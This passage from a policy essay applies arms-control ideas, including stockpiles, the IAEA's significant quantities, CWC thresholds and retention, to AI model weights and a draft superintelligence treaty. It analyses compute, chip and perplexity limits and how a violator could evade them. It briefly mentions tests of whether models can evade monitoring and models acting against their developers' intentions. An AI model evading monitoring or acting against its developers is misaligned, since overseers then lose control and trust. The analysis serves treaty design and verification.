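Each of those developers needs to download a model only once. An army has to keep replacing the chemical weapons it uses, so it builds a reserve, and the CWC's ban on stockpiling targets that reserve. The Convention doesn't define "stockpile", but the word ordinarily means a supply that somebody accumulates and keeps for later. That meaning fits shells and drums but fits a model's weights badly, because using a copy doesn't deplete it.

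### Tonnage and the size of an attack

Governments wanted thousands of tonnes of nerve agents, even though milligrams can kill a person, because nearly all the agent in an attack lands on empty ground, breaks down or drifts past soldiers in masks. In the first large gas attack of the First World War, near Ypres in April 1915, German troops released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine along about six kilometres of front. The cloud broke the Allied line and then dispersed, and a second attack of the same size would have needed another 150 tonnes. By the end of the war, the armies had released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

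The amount of chemical agent in an army's depots limited how large an area the army could attack at once and how long it could keep attacking. With half the stock, it could make half as many attacks, or attacks half as large. Generals could use the size of the stockpile in their planning, and negotiators could bargain over it.

Governments declared a total of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons under the CWC, more than nine-tenths of it held by Russia and the United States. The United States destroyed the last of this stockpile at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed it the same day. According to India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC, eight states declared stockpiles, and the last item destroyed was a rocket filled with sarin.

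That figure excludes whatever governments hid. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but in 2026 OPCW inspectors found munitions there that the Assad government had never declared. UN Geneva (2026) reported that they included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. France warned that the find had only begun to reveal the hidden programme, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. By September, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014, according to the UN's account in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

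The removal of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014 was incomplete, and Assad's air force went on to use sarin and chlorine. It was still worth doing, because losing 1,300 tonnes limited the scale on which the government could use chemical weapons. Each tonne destroyed reduces the threat, even if some of the stockpile remains.

### What a second copy adds

Deleting half of the copies of Model M would achieve almost nothing, because the extra copies added no capabilities. They protect the holder if a disk fails, but they also create more places from which the model could be stolen.

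The protection runs out much sooner than the risk does. Suppose that in any year each copy has a 1 per cent chance of accidental loss and a 1 per cent chance of theft, and that what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others:

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | about 2% |
| 10 | practically zero | about 10% |
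| 100 | practically zero | about 63% |

Real copies are not so independent, since one fire can destroy several and one administrator's password may give access to all of them. The general pattern still holds, though, and it gives a careful developer its own reasons to keep few copies. The RAND study of model security that Nevo and Karpur co-wrote recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems.

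An AI treaty could turn that advice into a rule. This would be a good rule because it would make theft harder, but it wouldn't change the holder's own abilities. A state that expected air strikes on its data centres might instead store a hundred copies in separate bunkers. Its neighbours would usefully learn that it was determined to keep the model, but the hundred copies would be no more capable than one.

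A numerical limit on copies would also leave the capability in place. If the treaty allowed each state two copies, every state would keep the whole capability and a backup. Only a limit of zero would remove the capability, and that is a ban on retaining the model. For weights, then, a ban on stockpiling adds almost nothing to a ban on retaining.

### Agents that reproduce

Biological weapons are the nearest physical precedent, because bacteria copy themselves. Thirty doublings would turn a milligram of bacteria into about a tonne. Some species can double every half hour, so in theory this would take fifteen hours. In practice, a producer would need large vessels and a great deal of nutrient, so states that wanted biological weapons in bulk built factories, as they did for nerve agents.

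The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The amount a state may hold therefore depends on what it can justify, not on a fixed limit in grams or tonnes. A laboratory that tests vaccines can justify a few vials of anthrax bacteria but not a tonne of them. A weapons plant could start from the same few vials, but the convention has to allow them because vaccine makers need them.

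The United States tried to use this wording after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979. Most of the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. In March 1980 American officials asked whether the Soviet Union had held the agent in quantities consistent with the treaty. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

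The many deaths were also weaker evidence of a large stock than they seemed. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues calculated in 1994 that the spores that escaped might have weighed less than a gram, although other estimates are much higher. A defensive laboratory could plausibly hold a gram. The Soviet Union did have an enormous illegal programme, so the suspicion was correct, but the outbreak alone couldn't have proved it.

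That programme included standby plants. The Soviet authorities built one at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war threatened. Between tests, the plant needed only seed cultures. An inspector who weighed the agent on site might have found little to object to, but would almost certainly have noticed the ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

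UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered a biological weapons programme by tracking imports of the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of it in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq had no good explanation, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The inspectors got their powers from the Security Council's terms after the 1991 Gulf War, since the Biological Weapons Convention would not have given them access to the country.

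American rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins are also stricter about things that can multiply. A researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin, a toxin, without registering with the government. There is no such allowance for virulent anthrax bacteria, because a small sample can grow into a large one.

The quantity of equipment and supplies was therefore more useful to inspectors as evidence than the quantity of the organism itself. Model M is a more extreme case than anthrax because copying it takes no nutrient and the first copy works without being grown into a larger amount. But Model M needs chips to run, and enough of them are as hard to explain away as fermenters.

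### Treaties that count programs and passwords

At least one treaty lets states make liability depend on how many copies of software a person holds. Under Article 6 of the Cybercrime Convention, signed in Budapest in 2001, a state may require "that a number of such items be possessed" before anyone is liable. In the text printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), "such items" covers both hacking programs and stolen passwords or access codes. A state could therefore make it a crime to hold ten viruses but not one. Each state sets the number itself, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

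The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* reproduces the declarations of all 82 parties, and only the United States used the option to declare that it would require a minimum number.

The American number is fifteen. It comes from an existing federal law on "access devices", such as card numbers, account numbers and codes, and Congress wrote that law with credit-card fraud in mind. According to the State Department's letter in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), a person must have fifteen or more of these devices for federal jurisdiction to apply. The figure separates cases big enough for federal prosecutors from smaller ones, and nobody seems to have chosen it as the point at which a collection of passwords becomes dangerous.

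It doesn't apply to viruses. The same letter says that American law did not directly criminalise possessing or distributing tools for damaging data or disrupting computer systems, so the United States opted out of the possession offence for such tools. Someone with criminal intent could therefore face a federal charge for possessing fifteen stolen passwords, but not for possessing fifteen viruses unless they also did something with them.

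Andorra, Argentina, Chile, Germany, Peru, Sri Lanka and Switzerland avoided the question of numbers in another way, by opting out of punishing possession. Argentina said its criminal law has no tradition of punishing preparatory acts. Israel dropped the offence for passwords but kept it for programs, roughly the reverse of what the United States did. Apart from these and a few partial exceptions, the parties undertook to punish possession of even one item if the holder has the necessary intent. The treaty has allowed states to set a minimum number of programs since 2001, but none has declared one.

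The UN's 2024 cybercrime convention does not offer this choice. Its Article 11, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), makes possessing "an item" with criminal intent an offence. It follows the Budapest text closely but leaves out the sentence about numbers. A state can still opt out of the possession offence, as it can under the Budapest Convention.

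The drafters of an AI treaty have no reason to count copies of Model M, so they could follow the UN text and refer to possession of "a copy".

### From chips to instances

If anything about Model M corresponds to tonnage, it is the computing capacity available to run it. The number of chips a holder has limits how many systems the model can attack at once and how many attacks it can sustain. An army's stock of nerve agent used to limit its attacks in the same two ways.

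Sixteen H100s are enough to load one copy of Model M and use it for many separate tasks, called instances, at the same time. The chips must read every weight from memory to produce one token, and together they can read Model M's terabyte of weights about fifty times a second. An instance running alone would therefore get at most about fifty tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens would use less than 1 per cent of the chips' computing capacity, so an operator has the chips work on other instances' tokens during the same pass through the weights.

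Computing speed and memory limit how many instances the operator can run. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Each token takes 2 × 10^12 operations, so the cluster can produce some 3,200 tokens a second, enough for about 63 instances at fifty tokens a second each. After loading the weights, the cluster has 280 gigabytes of memory left for working data for tasks in progress. A long task might need ten gigabytes, which leaves room for only 28 such tasks at once.

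The same range, scaled up, gives these rough figures:

| Chips | H100s or equivalent | Instances of Model M at once |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 16 | 28 to 63 |
| A thousand clusters | 16,000 | 28,000 to 63,000 |
| The data centre that trained Model M | 100,000 | 175,000 to 390,000 |
| All the world's AI chips, early 2026 | about 15 million | 26 million to 59 million |

The last row uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power of all AI chips sold and assumes, unrealistically, that they all run Model M.

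These numbers are much less fixed than a weight in tonnes. An operator who accepts ten tokens a second from each instance could, by the same arithmetic, run five times as many instances, provided the tasks are short enough to fit in memory. The result also depends on the chips, since eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can do about as much of this work as sixteen H100s.

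The model's design can matter even more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, like Model M, but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. It needs roughly a thirtieth of the arithmetic that Model M does, so memory would usually limit how many instances the chips could run. An inspector who counted the chips accurately could still be wrong about the number of instances by a factor of ten.

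How much a holder's running capacity matters depends on the prohibited capability. Breaking into ten thousand companies in a night would take far more computing than a holder with sixteen chips could do. But if the danger is that Model M can design a new nerve agent, one good answer may be enough, and a single cluster could produce that answer. The draft superintelligence treaty is meant to guard against even a single superintelligence, so a holder with little running capacity would still be a concern.

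Running capacity also differs from tonnage in that it limits the rate of use, not the total. Once an army has fired ten tonnes of nerve agent, it has none left. Sixteen chips running all year could produce about 100 billion tokens, and a thousand such clusters could produce the same amount in under nine hours. A holder with fewer chips can do the same work if it can wait.

### Rented and shared capacity

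A state with nerve agent usually owns it and stores it somewhere, but the computing capacity to run an AI model is easy to rent. At two dollars per chip per hour, renting a thousand clusters for a day costs $768,000. Buying them would cost around $500 million at the price given in the draft superintelligence treaty's commentary. A group with Model M on a portable drive could rent the clusters for a day and run tens of thousands of instances. It would have no chips before or after the rental, so an inspector who visited at either time would find only the drive.

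It is hard to say who would be stockpiling in this case, because the group has the weights but no chips, and the cloud company has the chips but no copy of the weights until Tuesday. Ordinary AI chips would fall outside the CWC's rule that components count separately, as aircraft and artillery do, because nobody designed them specifically for the prohibited use. If the rule applied strictly to chips, every large cloud company would hold prohibited systems before it had done anything.

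Sharing makes it harder to assign an amount of computing capacity to any one user. One loaded copy of Model M might serve sixty customers at once, with fifty-nine using it for accounting and one using it to look for a way into a power station. The prohibited use takes up a sixtieth of the cluster for perhaps an hour. As with copies, the holder with the most capacity is likely to be innocent, in this case a cloud company with many customers.

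The same company's chips could still worry a neighbouring state, because a government might requisition them in a crisis. A large chemical industry poses a similar risk, since a country could convert part of it to weapons production. But converting a plant takes time and the chemicals must be put into munitions, whereas loading Model M onto a cluster previously used for accounting work takes minutes.

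Another reason "stockpile" is the wrong verb for running capacity is that nobody can save it. If a chip stands idle for an hour, its owner can't add that hour to tomorrow's capacity, so they can't build up a year's capacity and use it in one night.

A holder can stockpile the model's output. For example, a military unit could run Model M quietly on sixteen chips for a year and keep every working exploit it finds. Spare copies of one exploit are useless, but two hundred different exploits could open two hundred kinds of system. Each stops working once the software's maker repairs the flaw and customers install the repair. This collection is much more like an arsenal than the weights are, because it grows with effort, its size matters, and the unit could use all of it on the same day. A ban on stockpiling could sensibly apply to it, even though two hundred exploits might fit on one memory stick.

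Article I of the CWC separately bans military preparations, and that clause fits the chips better than the ban on stockpiling. If the unit books a thousand clusters for the night it plans to attack a neighbour's power grid, it is doing something very like making military preparations. Prosecutors would have to prove what the booking was for, but they would at least have a contract showing the customer's name, the date and the number of chips.

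## Quantity thresholds and what could replace them in AI

An inspector needs a threshold to judge whether a booking for a thousand clusters is too large. Treaties set such thresholds in advance. The best-known is the "significant quantity", a term from nuclear safeguards rather than the CWC. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material in bombs.

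### Significant quantities of nuclear material

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing. Alongside it, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice that some is missing:

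| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, up to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

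The detection goals match the conversion times only roughly. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts nearly three weeks before the next one. The quantities are also disputed. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the IAEA's figures were several times too high.

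Even a debatable figure is useful, because inspectors can use it to convert a gap in the accounts into a number of possible bombs. A large reprocessing plant might separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If its operators can measure that to within 1 per cent, they could miss the loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore know that annual accounts alone are not enough for such a plant.

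### The CWC's thresholds

The CWC has nothing quite like this. Its thresholds are in the Verification Annex, a long supplement that sets out what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. The amounts below are for one year, and mostly for one plant or site:

| Chemicals | Declaration required | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (e.g. sarin, mustard gas) | All production, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | All declared production sites |
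| Schedule 2, BZ (an incapacitating agent) | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (e.g. phosgene) | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

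The Schedule 2 figures cover production, processing and consumption, while those for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals cover production only. Schedule 1 also has an absolute limit of one tonne on a state's total holdings, even for permitted purposes.

These thresholds determine who must file declarations and who is subject to inspection. The OPCW could not inspect every university chemistry department, and it would learn little from trying. Like the Schedules, the thresholds do not define a weapon. A state that makes 50 grams of sarin to assassinate somebody has made a chemical weapon, although a medical laboratory could make the same amount without declaring it.

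Thresholds also indicate how serious a breach is and how quickly somebody needs to find it. Significant quantities do this explicitly, while the CWC's thresholds do it loosely, through the differences between them. The declaration threshold for BZ, which the United States once put into bombs, is 30,000 times lower than the one for phosgene, which factories use by the tonne. Inspectors also give less warning where the risk is greater, with 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site.

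A laboratory may make 100 grams of nerve agent without a declaration. That is 10,000 lethal doses at ten milligrams each, but an army would need far more. The drafters could exempt small amounts because a small amount can do only limited harm.

### Why a model file has no significant quantity

A holder could evade a threshold set in bytes, the obvious unit for Model M, by compressing the model. Suppose a treaty set the significant quantity at one terabyte, the size of Model M's file. Rounding each of the trillion weights from eight bits to four would halve the file, and such rounding usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. A file half the size of the threshold could therefore keep nearly all of Model M's ability. In November 2025, Moonshot AI released a version of Kimi K2 that stores most of its trillion parameters in four bits each, in a file of about 600 gigabytes.

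Half of a model's weights might be almost useless or almost as useful as the full set, and there is no reason to expect them to be half as useful. If a thief's connection fails halfway through the transfer, the thief has every weight from half of the model's layers and none from the rest, and this partial model will produce gibberish. How useful a partial copy is depends largely on which weights are missing. Andrey Gromov and colleagues found in 2024 that they could remove a large share of the deeper layers from some open models and, after a little retraining, still get similar scores on multiple-choice questions.

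Ten people who each hold 800 grams of plutonium can pool it into one significant quantity, but if they each hold a tenth of Model M, they can exchange copies of their pieces until each has the complete model. A threshold that ignored small pieces would encourage this. Covering every piece would require a rule like the CWC's on components, and inspectors would have to recognise a hundred gigabytes of Model M among other files that look like random numbers.

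That leaves one complete copy as the only sensible quantity. It is a poor threshold because it doesn't distinguish a small breach from a large one. The conversion time is also very short, since a holder with suitable chips can read a terabyte from fast drives and load it in a few minutes. By the IAEA's reasoning, inspectors would have to notice a stolen copy within those minutes, which no inspectorate could do. A useful threshold has to measure something else, and the candidates are the computation that produces a model, the chips that perform it, and the model's resulting ability.

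### Training compute

The limits in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of the draft superintelligence treaty, are the most complete attempt to use computation. They work like this:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the treaty's agency.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts, supply the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data.
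- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training, meaning any training run after the first large one, is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

If the agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend that deadline. The agency may ask for checkpoints and order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. The Executive Council can also allow larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

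OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so its developer would have had to report it. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24, three times the threshold for the ban. The draft also counts any training, by anyone, on a model from before the treaty as post-training, so the developer of an existing model could not avoid the lower limit on post-training by calling further training a continuation of the original run.

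Compute serves the first purpose of a threshold well, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run beforehand from the number of parameters and tokens, just as a chemical company knows roughly how many tonnes it will make next year. The gap between the draft's reporting and prohibition thresholds also resembles the gap between the CWC's declaration and inspection thresholds. However, the draft is stricter because it prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while the CWC only subjects Schedule 3 plants to inspection when they exceed 200 tonnes.

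The thresholds leave gaps at the low end. Removing Model M's refusals by fine-tuning would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the amount that must be reported. In the distillation example, training a trillion-parameter student on 16 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just within the post-training limit. Generating those answers also took computation, but the draft counts only computation that optimises a model's parameters. The student therefore benefits from the teacher's huge training run, none of which counts towards the student's total.

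The article also applies its limits to "any training run", with no provision for adding successive runs together. The CWC's thresholds are annual totals, so a chemical plant cannot avoid them by making phosgene in small batches. A developer might split its post-training into ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The agency would receive a report of each run and could object, but it would receive no reports of runs just under 10^22 FLOP. An annual total for each model would close most of this gap.

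Compute is a much worse measure of how serious a breach is. Ten times as much plutonium makes roughly ten times as many bombs. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses ten times as much computation as one of 10^24, but nobody can say that the resulting model is ten times as dangerous, or dangerous at all.

The relation between compute and ability also keeps changing. As a precedent for numerical limits, If Anyone Builds It cites the START treaty of 1991, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Better engineering didn't let either side fit two warheads into the space of one in the count. Limits on the size of warships are a closer match for FLOP. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. German designers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, and built ships with eleven-inch guns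 that alarmed the British and French navies. (They also cheated, since the ships were over the limit.)

In AI, the equivalent of the welded hull is a better training algorithm or better data. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match Model M with 10^24 FLOP after about four and a half years, without breaking the main limit. After nine years, 10^22 FLOP would be enough, and nobody would have to report the run.

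Recent disclosures suggest that such a shift is well under way. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outsiders had assumed far more. 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, adds that many of the runs were far below 10^26. The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 could therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. The draft treaty's ban has a threshold a hundred times lower and would probably still cover them.

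The draft lets the agency keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually cover ordinary computers. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in less than seven years. A gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, could perform 10^21 operations in under five months. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this by slowing algorithmic progress, so the compute threshold would remain effective only as long as the ban on pursuing and publishing ideas did.

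### Chips

A FLOP limit is hard to check from outside because a computation leaves no physical material to measure, so the draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", which the agency must monitor. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are located together, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a task over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. If Anyone Builds It explains that the limit is meant to be high enough to spare private individuals and low enough to make a large illegal run impractically slow.

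The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform 1,980 trillion operations a second, twice its rate with 16-bit numbers. If sixteen of them work at half that speed:

- 16 × 1,980 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. The post-training ban is less secure because the same cluster would reach its 10^23 FLOP threshold in 73 days, and the owner could start from a strong open model.

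Chips do both of a threshold's jobs better than any other candidate. They are physical objects with serial numbers, so a treaty can require owners to declare them and inspectors can count them. Their number also gives a detection time, which FLOP limits alone do not. With the same assumptions, a hidden group of H100s would reach each level in the following times:

| Hidden H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
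|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

(Model M's developer took about a month to reach 10^26 on 100,000 chips because that example assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of full speed.)

If a thousand chips go missing from a warehouse, somebody could use them to pass 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. One could also work backwards from the time between inspections to something like a significant quantity. If inspectors count chips once a month, that quantity would be about 390, the number of chips that could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a month. Inspectors would still want an explanation for smaller losses, but they would treat a loss of 390 as an emergency.

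Better algorithms would also reduce this number. If the compute needed for the same ability halves every eight months, the number falls from 390 to sixteen in about three years. At that point, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do in a month what the ban was meant to prevent. Inspectors could count more often, but lowering the chip limit along with the FLOP limits is more promising, though it would bring more ordinary owners under inspection.

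Number formats cause a similar problem. The draft converts other chips into H100-equivalents by multiplying their speed by the length of the numbers they work on. A chip that uses 4-bit numbers can therefore perform twice as many operations per second as one that uses 8-bit numbers and get the same rating. If engineers can train models well with 4-bit numbers, sixteen H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 operations in one year instead of two.

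A determined violator could also spread the work across fifty clusters of sixteen chips, each in a different basement, and could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find them. In ordinary training, the slow connections between basements would leave the chips idle most of the time. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that cut communication about 500-fold by having each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others. They tested it on models far smaller than those a treaty would be meant to restrict.

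The limit also works better for training than for running a finished model. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that memory matters as well as speed but gives it less weight. American export rules, which also focused on speed, led Nvidia to design the H20 for Chinese customers. It has about a seventh of the H100's speed and slightly more memory. Someone could own 107 H20s without exceeding sixteen H100-equivalents, and would have eight times as much memory as someone with sixteen H100s. Running capacity often depends on memory, so the two holdings would not be equal, even though the treaty's unit implies that they are.

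A more serious problem is that someone who steals Model M can run it without training anything, on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. A chip threshold works as a significant quantity for training a new model, but it hardly works for a model that already exists.

### Perplexity

The remaining option is to measure the model itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they favoured perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

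To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability that it assigned to each token before seeing it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as a fair coin toss. Lower values mean better prediction.

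OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He expected "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

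Perplexity at least reflects algorithmic improvements that a FLOP count misses. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

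Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most damaging is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

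| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A very low loss would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an inspection, since such a model is almost certainly worth examining, but a higher loss would not be a good reason to skip one.

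According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could make the number worse on purpose, by changing training in ways that raise a model's loss but barely reduce its real ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, offer an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a developer chose an unusual training objective to raise the loss or for a legitimate reason. A threshold based on weight doesn't have this problem, because nobody can make eight kilograms of plutonium weigh less.

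Honest developers' figures can be hard to compare too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one company's model splits a thousand-word passage into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90, its total for the passage is 1,170. Another company's model that predicts the passage exactly as well, but splits it into 1,700 tokens, has a log-perplexity of 0.69. The second model would appear to be inside Pachocki's window and the first well outside it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models do use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead easily fixes this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily prepare a shared set of test texts. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, since a developer could train on them.

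Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a treaty limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues doubt that a perplexity limit would stay effective for long. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

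They also describe an "overhang". Companies under a limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and if one company broke the limit, or a thief stole the algorithms, AI capabilities could jump. They still support the proposal because they think a delay is valuable and an imperfect standard can improve. That seems right for a voluntary pause among a few companies that mostly want it to work. But a treaty has to hold against a party that wants to evade it, so it matters more that the number is easy to game.

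Perplexity is an even weaker guide to how serious a breach is. Pachocki wrote that he didn't know which capabilities would appear in his window. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on the scale. Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, which at least connects the limit to a consequence. But Constantin notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

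Later training can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. The developer knows the pretraining figure because it tested the earlier checkpoint, but an inspector who finds only a copy of the finished weights on somebody's drive may not be able to recover it.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check them. These measurements are closer to measuring seriousness than perplexity is. If a model can evade monitoring, inspectors may not detect its misuse in time, and if AI doubles the pace of research, inspections have to happen every six months instead of every year to keep up. But like any test of a finished model, these measurements can be made only after the developer has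 the model.

Kaplan would combine these measurements with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set number of days after training before it uses a model that advances the frontier for AI research. Inspectors of plutonium have time to act because a state physically needs at least a week to turn the metal into bomb parts, whatever it has promised. Amodei's proposal would create a similar interval by rule. A company that agreed to wait thirty days would give its auditors that long to test the model, but someone who stole a copy on the first day could use it immediately.

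## Retaining a copy

A waiting period can apply only to models that developers finish after agreeing to it. Suppose the developer finished Model M two years before any treaty existed. By the time the treaty takes effect, nobody is developing or producing the model, and its holders have already acquired their copies. They are only keeping the file, which Article I covers with the verb "retain". Retention matters more for weights than for nerve agent, because anyone who keeps one copy can use the model and make more copies.

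### Weapons made before the treaty

A treaty binds a state only from the day it enters into force for that state. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it when it acted. A state that filled its last sarin shell in 1990, before the CWC was in force, therefore didn't violate the treaty by producing it. But under the same articles, a continuing breach lasts as long as the conduct does. Retention continues for as long as the shells stay in the depot, so it can breach the CWC once the treaty binds the state.

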